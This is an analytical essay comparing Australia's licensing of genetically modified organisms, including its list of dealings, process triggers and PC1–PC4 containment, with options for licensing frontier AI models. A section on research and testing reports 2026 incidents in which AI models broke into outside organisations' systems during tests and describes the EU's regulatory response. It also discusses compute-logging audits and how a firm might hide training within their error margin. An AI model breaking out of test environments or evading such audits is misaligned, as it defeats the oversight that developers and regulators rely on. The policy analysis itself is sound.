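# Licensing genetically modified organisms: lessons for licensing frontier AI

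## Gene technology licensing and why it is compared with frontier AI

Gene technology licensing makes work with genetically modified organisms illegal unless the law or a regulator permits it. Australia has one of the most centralised versions. Under its Gene Technology Act 2000, a single official, the Gene Technology Regulator, decides on licences for laboratory research, clinical trials, field trials and commercial crops. *20 Years of Legislation* (O'Sullivan, Philips et al., 2022), a review co-written by staff of the regulator's office, describes this dedicated central regulator as unique to Australia. In recent years, lawyers and policy researchers have cited the scheme, or the longer history of genetic engineering behind it, as a guide to governing artificial intelligence.

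A genetically modified organism (GMO) is a living thing that has had its genes changed by gene technology or has inherited such a change. GMOs include a cotton plant with a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to caterpillars, a laboratory mouse with one gene switched off, and a virus stripped of its harmful genes so that it can carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Public debate is mostly about crops, but O'Sullivan and colleagues report that most applications in Australia now involve human medicine.

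The possible harms vary with the organism. A modified bacterium or virus might cause disease, infect a new host, or resist the drugs used against it. A modified food plant might be toxic or set off allergies. A plant that tolerates drought or weedkiller could become a weed, and its pollen could carry the new gene into wild relatives. Because GMOs reproduce, one that establishes itself outdoors can spread, and there may be no way to recall it. This is a large part of the case for requiring permission beforehand.

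### From a scientists' pause to a statute

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA, and to grow the result in bacteria. Some of them worried that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer in people. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter calling for a pause in certain experiments, and researchers complied. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, cites Paul Berg's recollection that academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause. Berg chaired the conference that followed, so he was an interested party, though Vermeer notes that the episode is widely regarded as a success.

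That conference met in 1975 at Asilomar, California, to decide whether the pause should end. About 140 people came, mostly scientists, with some lawyers, journalists and officials, and a delegation of five from the Soviet Union. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should go ahead, provided that the strength of the containment matched the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into four grades of risk, with precautions that ranged from laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench to air locks and compulsory showers. They expected even more protection from biological barriers, meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They wanted nobody to attempt some experiments yet, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing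 more than ten litres of any culture whose products might do harm.

The statement said that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", called for stricter standards at the beginning than later, and acknowledged that many of the hazards might turn out to be smaller than feared. It also warned that serious problems might arise once industry, medicine and agriculture used the methods on a large scale.

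The Asilomar proposals had no legal force. The organisers asked individual scientists to treat them as a guide until national bodies wrote their own codes. Australia's arrangements stayed voluntary for a quarter of a century. A committee of the Academy of Science oversaw the field from 1975, a Recombinant DNA Monitoring Committee followed in 1981, and the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Committee, a panel of independent scientific experts, took over in 1987. The Senate Community Affairs References Committee (2000), which examined the bill that ended this system, reported that researchers sought the panel's recommendations and complied with them by choice. The panel had little capacity to carry out audits and no legal basis for penalising anyone who ignored its recommendations.

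A parliamentary inquiry recommended legislation in 1992, chiefly to cover releases outside contained facilities. The federal and state governments negotiated until 1995 but gave up because they could not agree on a legislative model. They tried again from October 1997, and the government introduced a bill in June 2000. The Senate Community Affairs References Committee gives "community and industry perceptions and expectations" as a major driving force, and mentions no accident in its account of the bill's origins. Its terms of reference did include an alleged contamination by modified canola at Mount Gambier in South Australia, but by then the bill was already before Parliament. The interim regulator's office told the senators that people did not trust industry to judge its own risks, and that a voluntary system with so little credibility could make even safe products hard to sell. The demand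 for a statute therefore came partly from the need for a market, and not only from a wish to restrain the technology.

In *A Cautionary Tale* (2000), the Senate Community Affairs References Committee concluded that the bill was overdue and very welcome, but that the evidence supported a great deal of caution. *Explicit Recognition of the Precautionary Principle* recounts that the committee recommended, and the Senate then added, a clause missing from the original draft. Under this clause, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures to prevent it.

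The Act came into force on 21 June 2001. Its object is to protect people's health and safety, and the environment, by identifying and managing the risks of gene technology. It forbids any "dealing" with a GMO (such as making, breeding, growing, importing, transporting or disposing of it) unless a licence or one of the Act's less demanding alternatives covers the dealing.

Other governments regulate GMOs differently from Australia. The European Union authorises GMOs case by case, but lets member states ban the growing of GM crops on their territory. The United States passed no dedicated statute, and in 1986 divided responsibility for modified plants among the agencies already responsible for agriculture, food and drugs, and the environment. Canada uses a "product trigger" instead of Australia's "process trigger", so it regulates organisms with new traits, whatever technique produced them.

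### What a licence adds

A licence is permission that someone must hold before starting an activity. The regulator can refuse it, attach conditions to it, or revoke it. Registration only requires an operator to tell the authorities who it is and what it is doing. Disclosure rules require a company to publish information, such as test results, or give it to officials. Neither requires anyone's approval. Liability applies after harm has occurred, when the injured party sues.

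Most schemes mix these tools. The Australian one includes plenty of reporting and publication, but not liability. The Senate Community Affairs References Committee observed in *Other issues* (2000) that the bill did not specifically deal with who pays when modified crops contaminate a neighbour's conventional ones. An Australian licence therefore determines whether a grower may plant, but whether the neighbour can recover losses depends on other law.

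When nobody knows how dangerous a project is, a licensing rule makes it wait, whereas registration, disclosure and liability rules let it proceed while the public is exposed to the unknown risk. Licensing therefore burdens harmless projects the most, but it is the only one of the four that can stop a harmful project before it begins.

### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on large numbers of specialised chips, using an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts huge quantities of text and other data well. The weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model or train it further for purposes its developer never intended.

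A developer's control over a model depends on who has the weights. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot get the copies back. Australian law makes a similar distinction for genetically modified organisms, treating work inside a sealed laboratory quite differently from release into the environment.

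### Who makes the comparison, and what they conclude

Vermeer compares AI with four earlier technologies: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He finds no single best match and says the right model depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs great resources and physical assets that governments can monitor, the nuclear precedent may help. If the risks are minimal, the internet's light and largely private governance might be enough. He suggests genetic engineering as the model for AI that is both dangerous and easy to obtain. He thinks aggressive government controls on such AI might backfire, as they did with encryption.

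He draws on the moratorium and the professional norm in genetic engineering, though, rather than on GMO licensing. He contrasts the success of the 1974 pause with the failure to prevent the birth of the first gene-edited babies, which a Chinese scientist announced in 2018. That work broke national rules, and other researchers had known of it and not stopped it. He attributes the difference to the recombinant DNA researchers being a small community who agreed on a narrow, technical set of risks, while the editing of human embryos involved ethical disputes and many more interested parties. He argues that AI researchers have no such agreement about risk, and points to the March 2023 open letter asking for a pause in large AI experiments, which even many of its signatories ignored. He recommends building consensus through bodies that researchers and companies already trust, such as the US National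 Academies.

Australia's history complicates that advice. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Committee was roughly the kind of expert body Vermeer has in mind, and researchers followed its recommendations. Governments still replaced it, because it could not enforce anything and the public no longer considered it sufficient. Governance of a new technology may have to begin with norms, but in this case they did not hold public confidence once the products were close to being grown and sold.

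Powles and Yusoff (2024), of the University of Western Australia, argue for copying the statute itself in *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*. They were responding to a government proposal for "mandatory guardrails" on high-risk AI, under which developers would decide for themselves whether their systems counted as high-risk. They consider three features of the gene technology scheme worth copying. The regulator's only mission is protection, with no duty to promote the industry. Expert committees inform its decisions and shield them from lobbying. The public also has a say before any release into the environment.

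They also respond to the objection that AI is already "out of the bag", with uses too many and too mundane to regulate. They reply that the methods of molecular biology are widespread too, and that the regulator copes by moving routine work into exempt and low-risk categories while keeping oversight of the whole. This is a decent answer to the concern about the number of uses, but it doesn't address copying, because model weights are a digital file rather than a physical thing like a modified organism.

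Their boldest claim is that regulating a promising technology until it has a record of safe use saves innovation rather than stopping it. They offer no figures for this, and one of them, Yusoff, has since retreated from it. In *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* (2025), Yusoff concedes that the same approach applied to AI "would likely curb innovation and uptake", and argues that lawmakers should accept this when a law is meant to protect people's rights.

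Yusoff's article makes this case most fully. It compares the Gene Technology Act with the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and describes the Australian statute as "precautionary, high-touch, and granular" and the European one as more favourable to industry. Under the AI Act, companies that provide AI systems sort their own products into risk categories and often certify their own compliance, whereas under the Gene Technology Act an independent regulator assesses the information applicants supply. Yusoff concludes that Australia's AI law should have a protective purpose, oversight that starts before a product reaches the market, standing committees of technical and ethical experts, and in-house safety bodies modelled on the committees that already check GMO work inside universities and companies.

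Two of Yusoff's supporting points are weak. Yusoff cites the Act as proof that law can keep pace with technology, but the Act took effect nine years after the parliamentary recommendation. Yusoff also describes the precautionary principle as only implicit in the Act, overlooking the clause that the Senate added. Neither error undermines the main contrast, which is about who assesses the risk.

Yusoff writes mainly about AI in health care, such as diagnostic software, fertility apps and programs that write up a doctor's notes, which is a more serious limit for anyone interested in frontier models. A short passage on general-purpose models mostly describes the documentation, testing and incident reports that European law requires of their developers. Yusoff focuses on health partly because of scale. By Yusoff's count, the regulator has assessed 944 applications in its two main licence streams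 since 2001, or about forty a year, while about 650 AI companies have their headquarters in Australia alone. Yusoff proposes overseeing AI sector by sector, for instance through oversight bodies inside hospitals.

That remedy does not carry over to a frontier model, which serves every sector at once. A diagnostic tool has a stated purpose, a known group of patients and a hospital responsible for it. A frontier model may draft contracts, fix software and help an intruder look for weaknesses in a network, and its developer cannot list the uses in advance. But there are far fewer frontier models to review, because few companies can afford to train them. An office that handles forty licence applications a year could probably examine each new model closely. The harder part of extending Yusoff's case is deciding what the office should examine before the people who will determine the model's uses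 have seen it.

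## Which activities need permission

Australia's Gene Technology Act forbids any dealing with a GMO that it does not specifically allow, so a scientist planning a new experiment with one has to find a provision that allows it.

Section 10 of Australia's *Gene Technology Act 2000* lists nine activities that count as dealing with a GMO: experimenting with it, making or developing it, breeding it, propagating it, using it to manufacture something else, growing or culturing it, importing it, transporting it and disposing of it. Possessing, supplying or using a GMO also counts if done for the purposes of one of those activities or in the course of it. The definition therefore covers laboratory work done long before there is a product to sell.

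The Act defines an organism as any biological entity that is viable, can reproduce or can transfer genetic material. Modified canola seed therefore falls under the Act, but oil pressed from the seed does not, because it can't grow into anything. Food regulators deal with the oil instead. The Act makes an exception for patients who have had gene therapy in their body cells, who would otherwise count as GMOs.

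The more serious of the two main offences is dealing with a GMO outside every lawful route while knowing this or being reckless about it. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of 500 penalty units (a penalty unit is a sum the government adjusts from time to time). This rises to five years or 2,000 units if the offence causes or is likely to cause significant damage, and the offender intended the damage or was reckless about it. The lesser offence carries a fine of up to 50 units in ordinary cases, and the prosecution need not prove that the person knew the dealing lacked authority. Both offences require that the person knew the organism was a GMO, so a farmer who unknowingly grows a neighbour's stray modified seed commits neither.

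### The lawful routes

| Route | What it covers | Who decides beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt dealing | Listed kinds of contained work with very low risk | Nobody |
| Notifiable low risk dealing | Other listed kinds of contained work | An institutional biosafety committee |
| Contained-use licence (DNIR) | Contained work on neither list | The regulator, within 90 working days |
| Release licence (DIR) | Any intentional release into the open environment | The regulator, within 150 to 255 working days |
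| Inadvertent-dealings licence | Disposal of a GMO that someone acquired by accident | The regulator, by a shortened procedure |
| Emergency dealing determination | Dealings that respond to an urgent threat | The minister |
| GMO Register | Dealings that no longer need an individual licence | The regulator, once for everyone |

Some GMO work, known as exempt dealings, does not need the regulator's approval. Under the Australian Government's *Gene Technology Regulations 2001*, a dealing is exempt if it is of a listed kind, involves no modification beyond those on the list, and involves no intentional release. A typical example is cloning a harmless gene in a weakened laboratory bacterium, which a researcher can start the same day without applying to anyone.

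Notifiable low risk dealings, which include much work with modified laboratory mice, don't need the regulator's individual approval either. The researcher submits a written proposal to an institutional biosafety committee, which checks that the work belongs on the list. The committee records who has suitable training and which facilities are suitable, and the regulator must normally have certified those facilities. The work must match the description in the record, and the authorisation lasts five years.

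Which of the two main licences is needed depends on whether anyone intends to release the organism. The Act counts any intentional release into the open environment, even with measures to limit the organism's spread, so a small fenced trial with every flower bagged to stop pollen escaping is still a release. The deadline for deciding on a release ranges from 150 working days for a limited trial that poses no significant risk to 255 for an application without such limits. Time the regulator spends waiting for information from the applicant does not count.

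An applicant may ask for a licence that covers a single dealing or every dealing with a class of GMOs, and that authorises particular people, a class of people or everybody. One seed company's licence can therefore cover thousands of farmers who have never contacted the regulator.

The remaining routes deal with awkward cases. Disposing of a GMO is itself a dealing, so a person who discovers an unlicensed GMO in a shipment needs a lawful way to destroy it. The regulator can treat that person as having applied for a licence. The minister used the emergency power in 2007 to authorise a genetically modified vaccine during an outbreak of horse flu. The GMO Register lists dealings with a good enough record that anyone may carry them out, subject to any conditions on the Register. Its first entry was for carnations with altered flower colour. Reformers have proposed replacing several of these routes,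 but they are still in force.

### Process and product triggers

Australia's Gene Technology Act covers organisms made using gene technology, and regulators consider how risky an organism is only after establishing that it is covered. Canada uses a product trigger, which looks for new traits, so officials assess canola that tolerates a weedkiller whether breeders inserted a gene or caused a mutation with chemicals. Australia licenses the canola with the inserted gene but leaves the chemically mutated canola outside the Act, although a weed that picked up the tolerance from either would be just as hard to kill.

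That comparison is the best argument for a product trigger, since the harm comes from what the organism does. The main argument for a process trigger is timing. A scientist knows at the start of an experiment whether it uses gene technology, but may not know for years what traits the resulting organism will have, so a rule about traits can't easily govern the work that discovers them. Such a rule also requires somebody to decide which traits count as new, and the person best placed to decide is often the developer, who would rather not apply for permission.

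A process trigger, which requires permission based on the technique used, becomes outdated as techniques change, as Australia found with gene editing. The Act defines gene technology as any technique for modifying genetic material except sexual reproduction, homologous recombination (a natural exchange of matching DNA), and any other techniques the regulations exclude. The original regulations also excluded mutant organisms that had received no foreign DNA, so plant breeders could keep using radiation and chemicals to produce random mutations.

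Biologists then developed site-directed nucleases, enzymes that cut DNA at a chosen place. CRISPR-Cas9 is the best known. In the simplest use, called SDN-1, a scientist makes the cut and leaves the cell to repair it, which usually adds or deletes a few letters of DNA and often disables the gene. In SDN-2, the scientist also supplies a template to guide the repair towards a small, chosen change. In SDN-3, the template carries a longer sequence, such as a whole new gene.

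An SDN-1 plant contained no foreign DNA but was made with a gene-modification technique. Supporters of exempting these plants argued that the same change could arise in nature, so it posed no extra risk and inspectors could not prove its origin. Opponents replied that the enzyme could also cut in unintended places, that a tiny change could have a large effect, and that the products had no long record of safe use.

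The Australian regulator began a technical review in 2016, and in 2019 the government amended the regulations so that SDN-1 organisms are not GMOs while SDN-2 and SDN-3 organisms are. An SDN-1 organism is still a GMO if it carries any other modification made by gene technology that the regulations don't also exclude. Courts in other jurisdictions with process triggers had already decided differently. New Zealand's High Court ruled in 2014 that comparable edits produced GMOs, and the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result for new mutation techniques in 2018.

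Australia's rule is easy to apply but hard to defend on grounds of risk. An SDN-2 edit may change a single letter of DNA and be identical to a natural mutation, yet it needs authorisation because the scientist used a template. The Act rightly left the detail to regulations, which the government could amend without a new statute, but the amendment still came seven years after the first demonstrations of CRISPR as an editing tool.

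### An equivalent list for AI

An AI statute with the same structure would need its own list of dealings. The eight activities below cover most of what a developer does with a frontier model, and some are much easier for outsiders to observe than others.

| Activity | Nearest dealing with a GMO | What an authority could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model from scratch | Make or develop | Large sites, chips and power use; the purpose only from company logs |
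| Fine-tune (train an existing model further) | Breed | Little, as the job may be small |
| Distil (train one model on another's answers) | Breed | Bulk collection of answers, if the developer of the original model reports it |
| Store weights | Possess | Almost nothing without an inspection |
| Copy or transfer weights | Propagate, transport or import | Almost nothing without network records |
| Use a model internally | Experiment, or use in manufacture | Company records only |
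| Offer hosted access | No close match | The service itself, which officials can buy and test |
| Publish weights | Release | The publication, once it has happened |

Training is the most visible activity inside a company, because a frontier run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but outsiders can't tell from looking at a building full of chips whether it is training a new model or answering customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job with its chip-hours and details such as its type, user and model, so that auditors could check how much computing goes into making models more capable. They concede that their basic method would not work against a company determined to cheat, but argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6%. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown, but it would suit a licensing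 office equally well. However, a very large company could still hide a substantial training run within a 6% error.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the public can't see what happens inside AI companies. It gives figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access to its internal systems. These arrangements are voluntary, but a licensing authority could require this kind of access before allowing a company to train a model.

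An AI licensing law would have to settle whether it covers a model's descendants, meaning models made from it by fine-tuning or distillation. The Australian definition of a GMO includes an organism that inherits a trait produced by gene technology, so nobody can avoid the Act by crossing a GMO with an ordinary plant. If an AI law covered only original models, a developer could avoid it by training a licensed model a little further. But covering all descendants would mean regulating a student who adapts a small open-weight model to sort recipes. Under Australia's approach, the law would include all descendants and regulations would then exempt the trivial ones.

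Distillation is harder to police. A laboratory can usually find an inserted gene in a plant's offspring, but a distilled model may share no weights with the original model. Distillation also blurs the distinction between seed and oil. Canola oil can't grow and a model's answers can't run on a computer, but a developer who collects enough of those answers can train a rough substitute for the model.

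Internal use should also require permission, even though no customer is involved. A company may set its newest model to write software or help design the next model, which resembles using a GMO to manufacture something else. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and that California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, already requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

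Hosted access needs its own licensing route because it doesn't fit either Australian licence, the one for contained work or the one for release. The weights stay on the developer's machines, as a modified virus stays in its laboratory, but the work isn't contained because the model's answers and actions reach millions of people. It also differs from release because the developer can still switch the model off.

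### Compute, capability or the developer

A list of dealings also needs a definition of which models it covers, or every phone keyboard that predicts the next word would need a licence. Lawmakers have mostly used a compute threshold. For a model that uses all its weights on every piece of text, engineers estimate the number of training operations as

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens,

where tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 30 trillion tokens, takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the 10²⁶ at which California's law begins. Later stages of training add to the total.

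This is a process trigger, and like Australia's, it lets developers calculate before they start whether they need permission. It also has the same weakness, because the number of operations is only a proxy for what the model can do, and better methods produce more capability from each operation.

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone would miss some highly capable models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also said that rules should consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Anthropic had called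 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, a threshold McCandlish expects to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals'.

The disclosure covers most but not all models. A LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶. A licensing threshold set there might therefore still cover a developer's largest model but miss its cheaper ones. backslashN's wider concern was that proposed international agreements depend on monitoring large computing clusters, while smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough for dangerous work.

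Lowering the line could burden smaller developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a draft federal bill that sets it at 10²⁵. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his October warning that the bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In late November he added that smaller developers would bear costs that better-funded laboratories could absorb. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he compared the proposed line with leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison, since some frontier models evidently needed less than a tenth of 10²⁷. The concern about small firms still applies, and probably becomes stronger as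 computing gets cheaper and more of them cross any fixed line.

A capability trigger would depend on what a model can do, without using a stand-in. For example, the law might require permission for any model that can break into a well-defended network without help. This is close to Canada's approach to new traits and has the same timing problem, because testers can't examine a model until somebody has trained it. A capability trigger therefore can't, on its own, control the training run that produces the capability, though it can control internal use, hosted access and publication.

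A proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would partly solve this problem. Companies would agree limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Each company would hold back at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan considers loss a good research tool and notes that researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after that first stage. But it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss could therefore miss much of what a regulator would most want to know.

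The law could also base the requirement on who the developer is. SB 53 partly does this, because its heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model above the compute line and have annual revenue over $500 million. A test based on the company answers much of Sacks's objection, and a rich company couldn't escape it by training more efficiently. But it would miss a new firm with plenty of investment and no sales, or a thief with a stolen copy of a model. Australia's prohibition applies to any person who deals with a GMO, however small the operation, and the regulator considers the applicant's suitability only when deciding on a licence.

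No single trigger is enough. Compute or the size of the developer should determine who must notify the regulator before training, and test results should determine which permission the finished model needs. The Australian scheme works similarly, since the technique determines whether the work is regulated, and the organism and the place determine which kind of permission it needs. The compute threshold can be set low, provided that most of the models it covers go straight to an exempt list.

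### Research and testing before release

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for licensing development. They proposed requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely and, potentially, another to develop it. They argued, in part, that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and that a model can spread through theft before anyone has decided to release it.

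The EU's AI Act is product law and applies from a later stage, when a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before then. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, and the European Commission had to decide how the exclusion applied.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's view that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed. He said the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it was a stretch to treat an escaped agent as one that a company had put into service (Euronews, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*,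 2026). An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

The Commission's two positions are consistent only if a developer's duties begin at training but can't be enforced until there is some contact with the market. That would be odd for a law about risk. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, but this achieves little if the model was never on that market.

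Pistillo interprets the text more broadly than Scannell does. On one reading, the exclusion for testing ends once a company puts a system to use internally, because that also counts as putting it into service. A separate exclusion, in Article 2(6), covers models built and used only for scientific research, and Pistillo reads it narrowly. He draws on the EU's chemicals law, which regulates controlled laboratory experiments more leniently than research aimed at a product. By that standard, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but one built to improve the company's next product would not. He treats the question as open, and his argument helps the Commission only if the escaped models were already in service internally, not just being tested.

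The Commission is nevertheless preparing formal investigations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that they could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, and that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. As of 6 December, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission sent those requests after it judged the documents volunteered by both companies insufficient.

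Commission officials have compared the escapes to a virus getting out of a laboratory. In Australia, the scientist who modified such a virus would have needed a legal basis before making it, because experimenting and making are the first two dealings on the list. The dispute would be about whether the laboratory had been secure enough for the work, and a prosecutor would not need to argue that the escape amounted to a product launch.

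## Containment levels for laboratories and for AI systems

Australia grades facilities that work with genetically modified organisms from physical containment level 1 (PC1), for the least dangerous organisms, to PC4, for the most dangerous. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator (OGTR) publishes requirements for each level, including the air pressure in the rooms. If a modified virus escaped from a laboratory, investigators would ask whether the building met the containment level required for the work.

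### Setting the level

The choice of containment level usually starts with the organism's risk group. An Australian and New Zealand laboratory standard sorts microbes into four groups by how badly they harm people or animals, how easily they spread and whether treatment exists. Microbes in Risk Group 1 rarely make healthy people ill. Salmonella belongs in Group 2, the tuberculosis bacterium in Group 3 and the Ebola virus in Group 4.

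The containment level also depends on the modification. Notifiable low risk dealings have a minimum level of PC1, PC2 or PC3, depending on the kind of work. If a modification makes a microbe more harmful, the work generally needs a licence instead, and the licence specifies the level. OGTR's *Guide to Physical Containment Levels and Facility Types* (2013) says the regulator may use the risk groups as guidance when setting that level.

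The required containment level is a minimum. A scientist may do PC2 work in a suitable PC3 laboratory, but must then follow the PC3 rules. The rules also depend on quantity, and anyone growing more than 25 litres of a single GMO generally needs a facility certified for large-scale work.

### From PC1 to PC4

| Level | Typical work | Entry and air | Waste | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | Laboratory mice with low-risk modifications | Authorised people only; no special air pressure | Staff kill the GMO before or during disposal | A biosafety committee records who is suitably trained |
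| PC2 | Most research with modified microbes, plants and animals | As PC1, with a ventilated safety cabinet for work that creates airborne droplets | As PC1 | As PC1, plus any training a licence requires |
| PC3 | Microbes up to Risk Group 3 | Airlock; air flows inwards and leaves through fine filters | Staff decontaminate everything before it leaves | Before work starts, and again when needed to stay proficient |
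| PC4 | Work whose licence demands the strictest level | Shower airlock; air pressure falls from room to room towards the work area | As PC3, including the shower water | Theory, supervised practice and a test of competence |

The biggest step is from PC2 to PC3, where the building itself must help with containment. OGTR's *Guidelines for Certification of a Physical Containment Level 3 Facility* (2022) require the air pressure in the work area to stay at least 50 pascals below the pressure outside. This difference is only about a two-thousandth of normal air pressure, but it makes air leak in through any gap instead of out. It must not fall below 25 pascals when someone opens an airlock door, and an alarm sounds if the pressure drifts by 15 pascals for more than two minutes. The supply and exhaust fans are linked so that if one fails, contaminated air isn't pushed out of the building.

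New PC3 facilities must have an autoclave (a steam steriliser) built into the wall, with an outer door that stays shut until the load has completed a successful cycle. Staff leave phones and bags outside. They may use needles and other sharp objects only when there is no alternative.

A PC4 facility is a sealed space in its own building or in an isolated part of one. OGTR's *Guidelines for Certification of a Physical Containment Level 4 Facility* (2007) require workers to change out of street clothes on the way in and shower on the way out. At least one other person must monitor anyone handling GMOs, preferably from outside through a window or by camera. Staff check the airflow every day before starting work. Managers track absences, since an unexplained illness may be the first sign of an exposure.

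Even these buildings leak some air. In a pressure test, a new PC3 or PC4 facility may leak up to 120 litres a minute, and a PC4 facility already in use may leak up to 1,200. The rules therefore combine several barriers so that a small failure in one does not release the organism.

### Certification, transport and disposal

A facility needs a certificate separate from the permission for the work done there. Before applying, the operator inspects the facility against the requirements, and can use a form such as OGTR's *Application Checklist for a Physical Containment Facility Level 2 Laboratory*. The Australian Government's regulations give the regulator 90 days to decide. Officials always inspect a PC4 facility before certifying it, and OGTR's *Guidance for certification of a PC3 facility* (2022) says they typically inspect PC3 facilities too. The regulator can give an operator a written exemption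 from a particular requirement.

OGTR's *Operations of the Gene Technology Regulator Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) records 2,309 certified facilities at the end of June 2025. Of these, 289 were PC1, 1,984 were PC2, 31 were PC3 and five were PC4. Certificates for the higher levels generally last three years.

OGTR's *Guidelines for the Transport, Storage and Disposal of GMOs* (2011) extend containment to organisms in transit. A PC3 microbe travels inside three sealed containers, the inner two unbreakable, along with enough disinfectant to deal with a spill. The sender records what was sent, who carried it and whether the full consignment arrived, and keeps the record for three years. Nobody may move a PC4 organism without the regulator's prior written approval.

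Researchers may store many PC1 and PC2 organisms outside a certified facility if they keep an inventory and choose a site that isn't prone to flooding. PC3 and PC4 organisms must stay inside unless the regulator agrees otherwise. Staff must normally kill an organism before disposing of it. They may compost plant waste in a concrete bay, but must remove the seeds first and then check every month for new plants until none have appeared for six months.

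### Weakened organisms

Biological containment applies the Asilomar idea of working with organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the American geneticist Roy Curtiss produced χ1776, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. It needed nutrients rarely available in nature, and bile salts killed it. The strain was safer than ordinary ones but grew so poorly that many researchers disliked using it.

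The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set a numerical standard for such strains. Its stricter grade allowed no more than about one bacterium in 100 million to survive or pass on the inserted DNA under specified test conditions. A litre of dense culture holds roughly 10¹² bacteria, so a one-litre spill of a strain that met this standard could still leave 10,000 survivors.

Regulators treat weakened organisms as a supplement to physical barriers. An older version of NIH's *Appendix G* let researchers in high-level laboratories choose between kinds of containment equipment, depending on how much biological containment their organisms provided. Australia makes a similar allowance by exempting some work with weakened bacteria.

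### When containment fails

In the year to June 2025, the OGTR recorded 87 findings of non-compliance at 18 certified facilities. Work practices accounted for 37 and building structure for 33. The remaining 17 involved control measures (4), governance (4), equipment (3), training and authorisation (3), transport, storage and disposal (2), and reporting (1). The office inspected 128 facilities that year, so if all the findings came from inspections, about one in seven inspected facilities was non-compliant. The counts don't separate serious breaches from trivial ones or show how often organisms escaped.

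Some licence holders also broke rules about handling GMOs. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, moved freezers of GMOs between PC4 facilities without notifying the regulator before or afterwards. The licence covered research on henipaviruses, a group that includes the deadly Hendra and Nipah viruses. At the University of Queensland, people with no training in the licence conditions removed GMOs from storage and prepared them for disposal. The regulator concluded that neither case had created additional risk, because the organisms had stayed contained. But the university couldn't produce a disposal record, so it would have struggled to prove that everything had reached the incinerator.

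A well-documented escape in Britain in 2007 involved a virus that had not been genetically modified. Foot-and-mouth disease, which is highly contagious among cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out on farms near Pirbright in Surrey. A government-funded research institute and a vaccine manufacturer, Merial, shared a site there, and both used the strain that infected the animals. The Health and Safety Executive's *Final Report on Potential Breaches of Biosecurity at the Pirbright Site 2007* concluded that live virus had probably entered the drains and leaked into the soil from damaged pipes, and that construction vehicles had then probably carried contaminated mud past the first infected farm.

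Brian Spratt's independent 2007 review of the site found that people had worried about the old pipes for years. The institute, Merial and the government had discussed replacing them, but nobody had provided the money.

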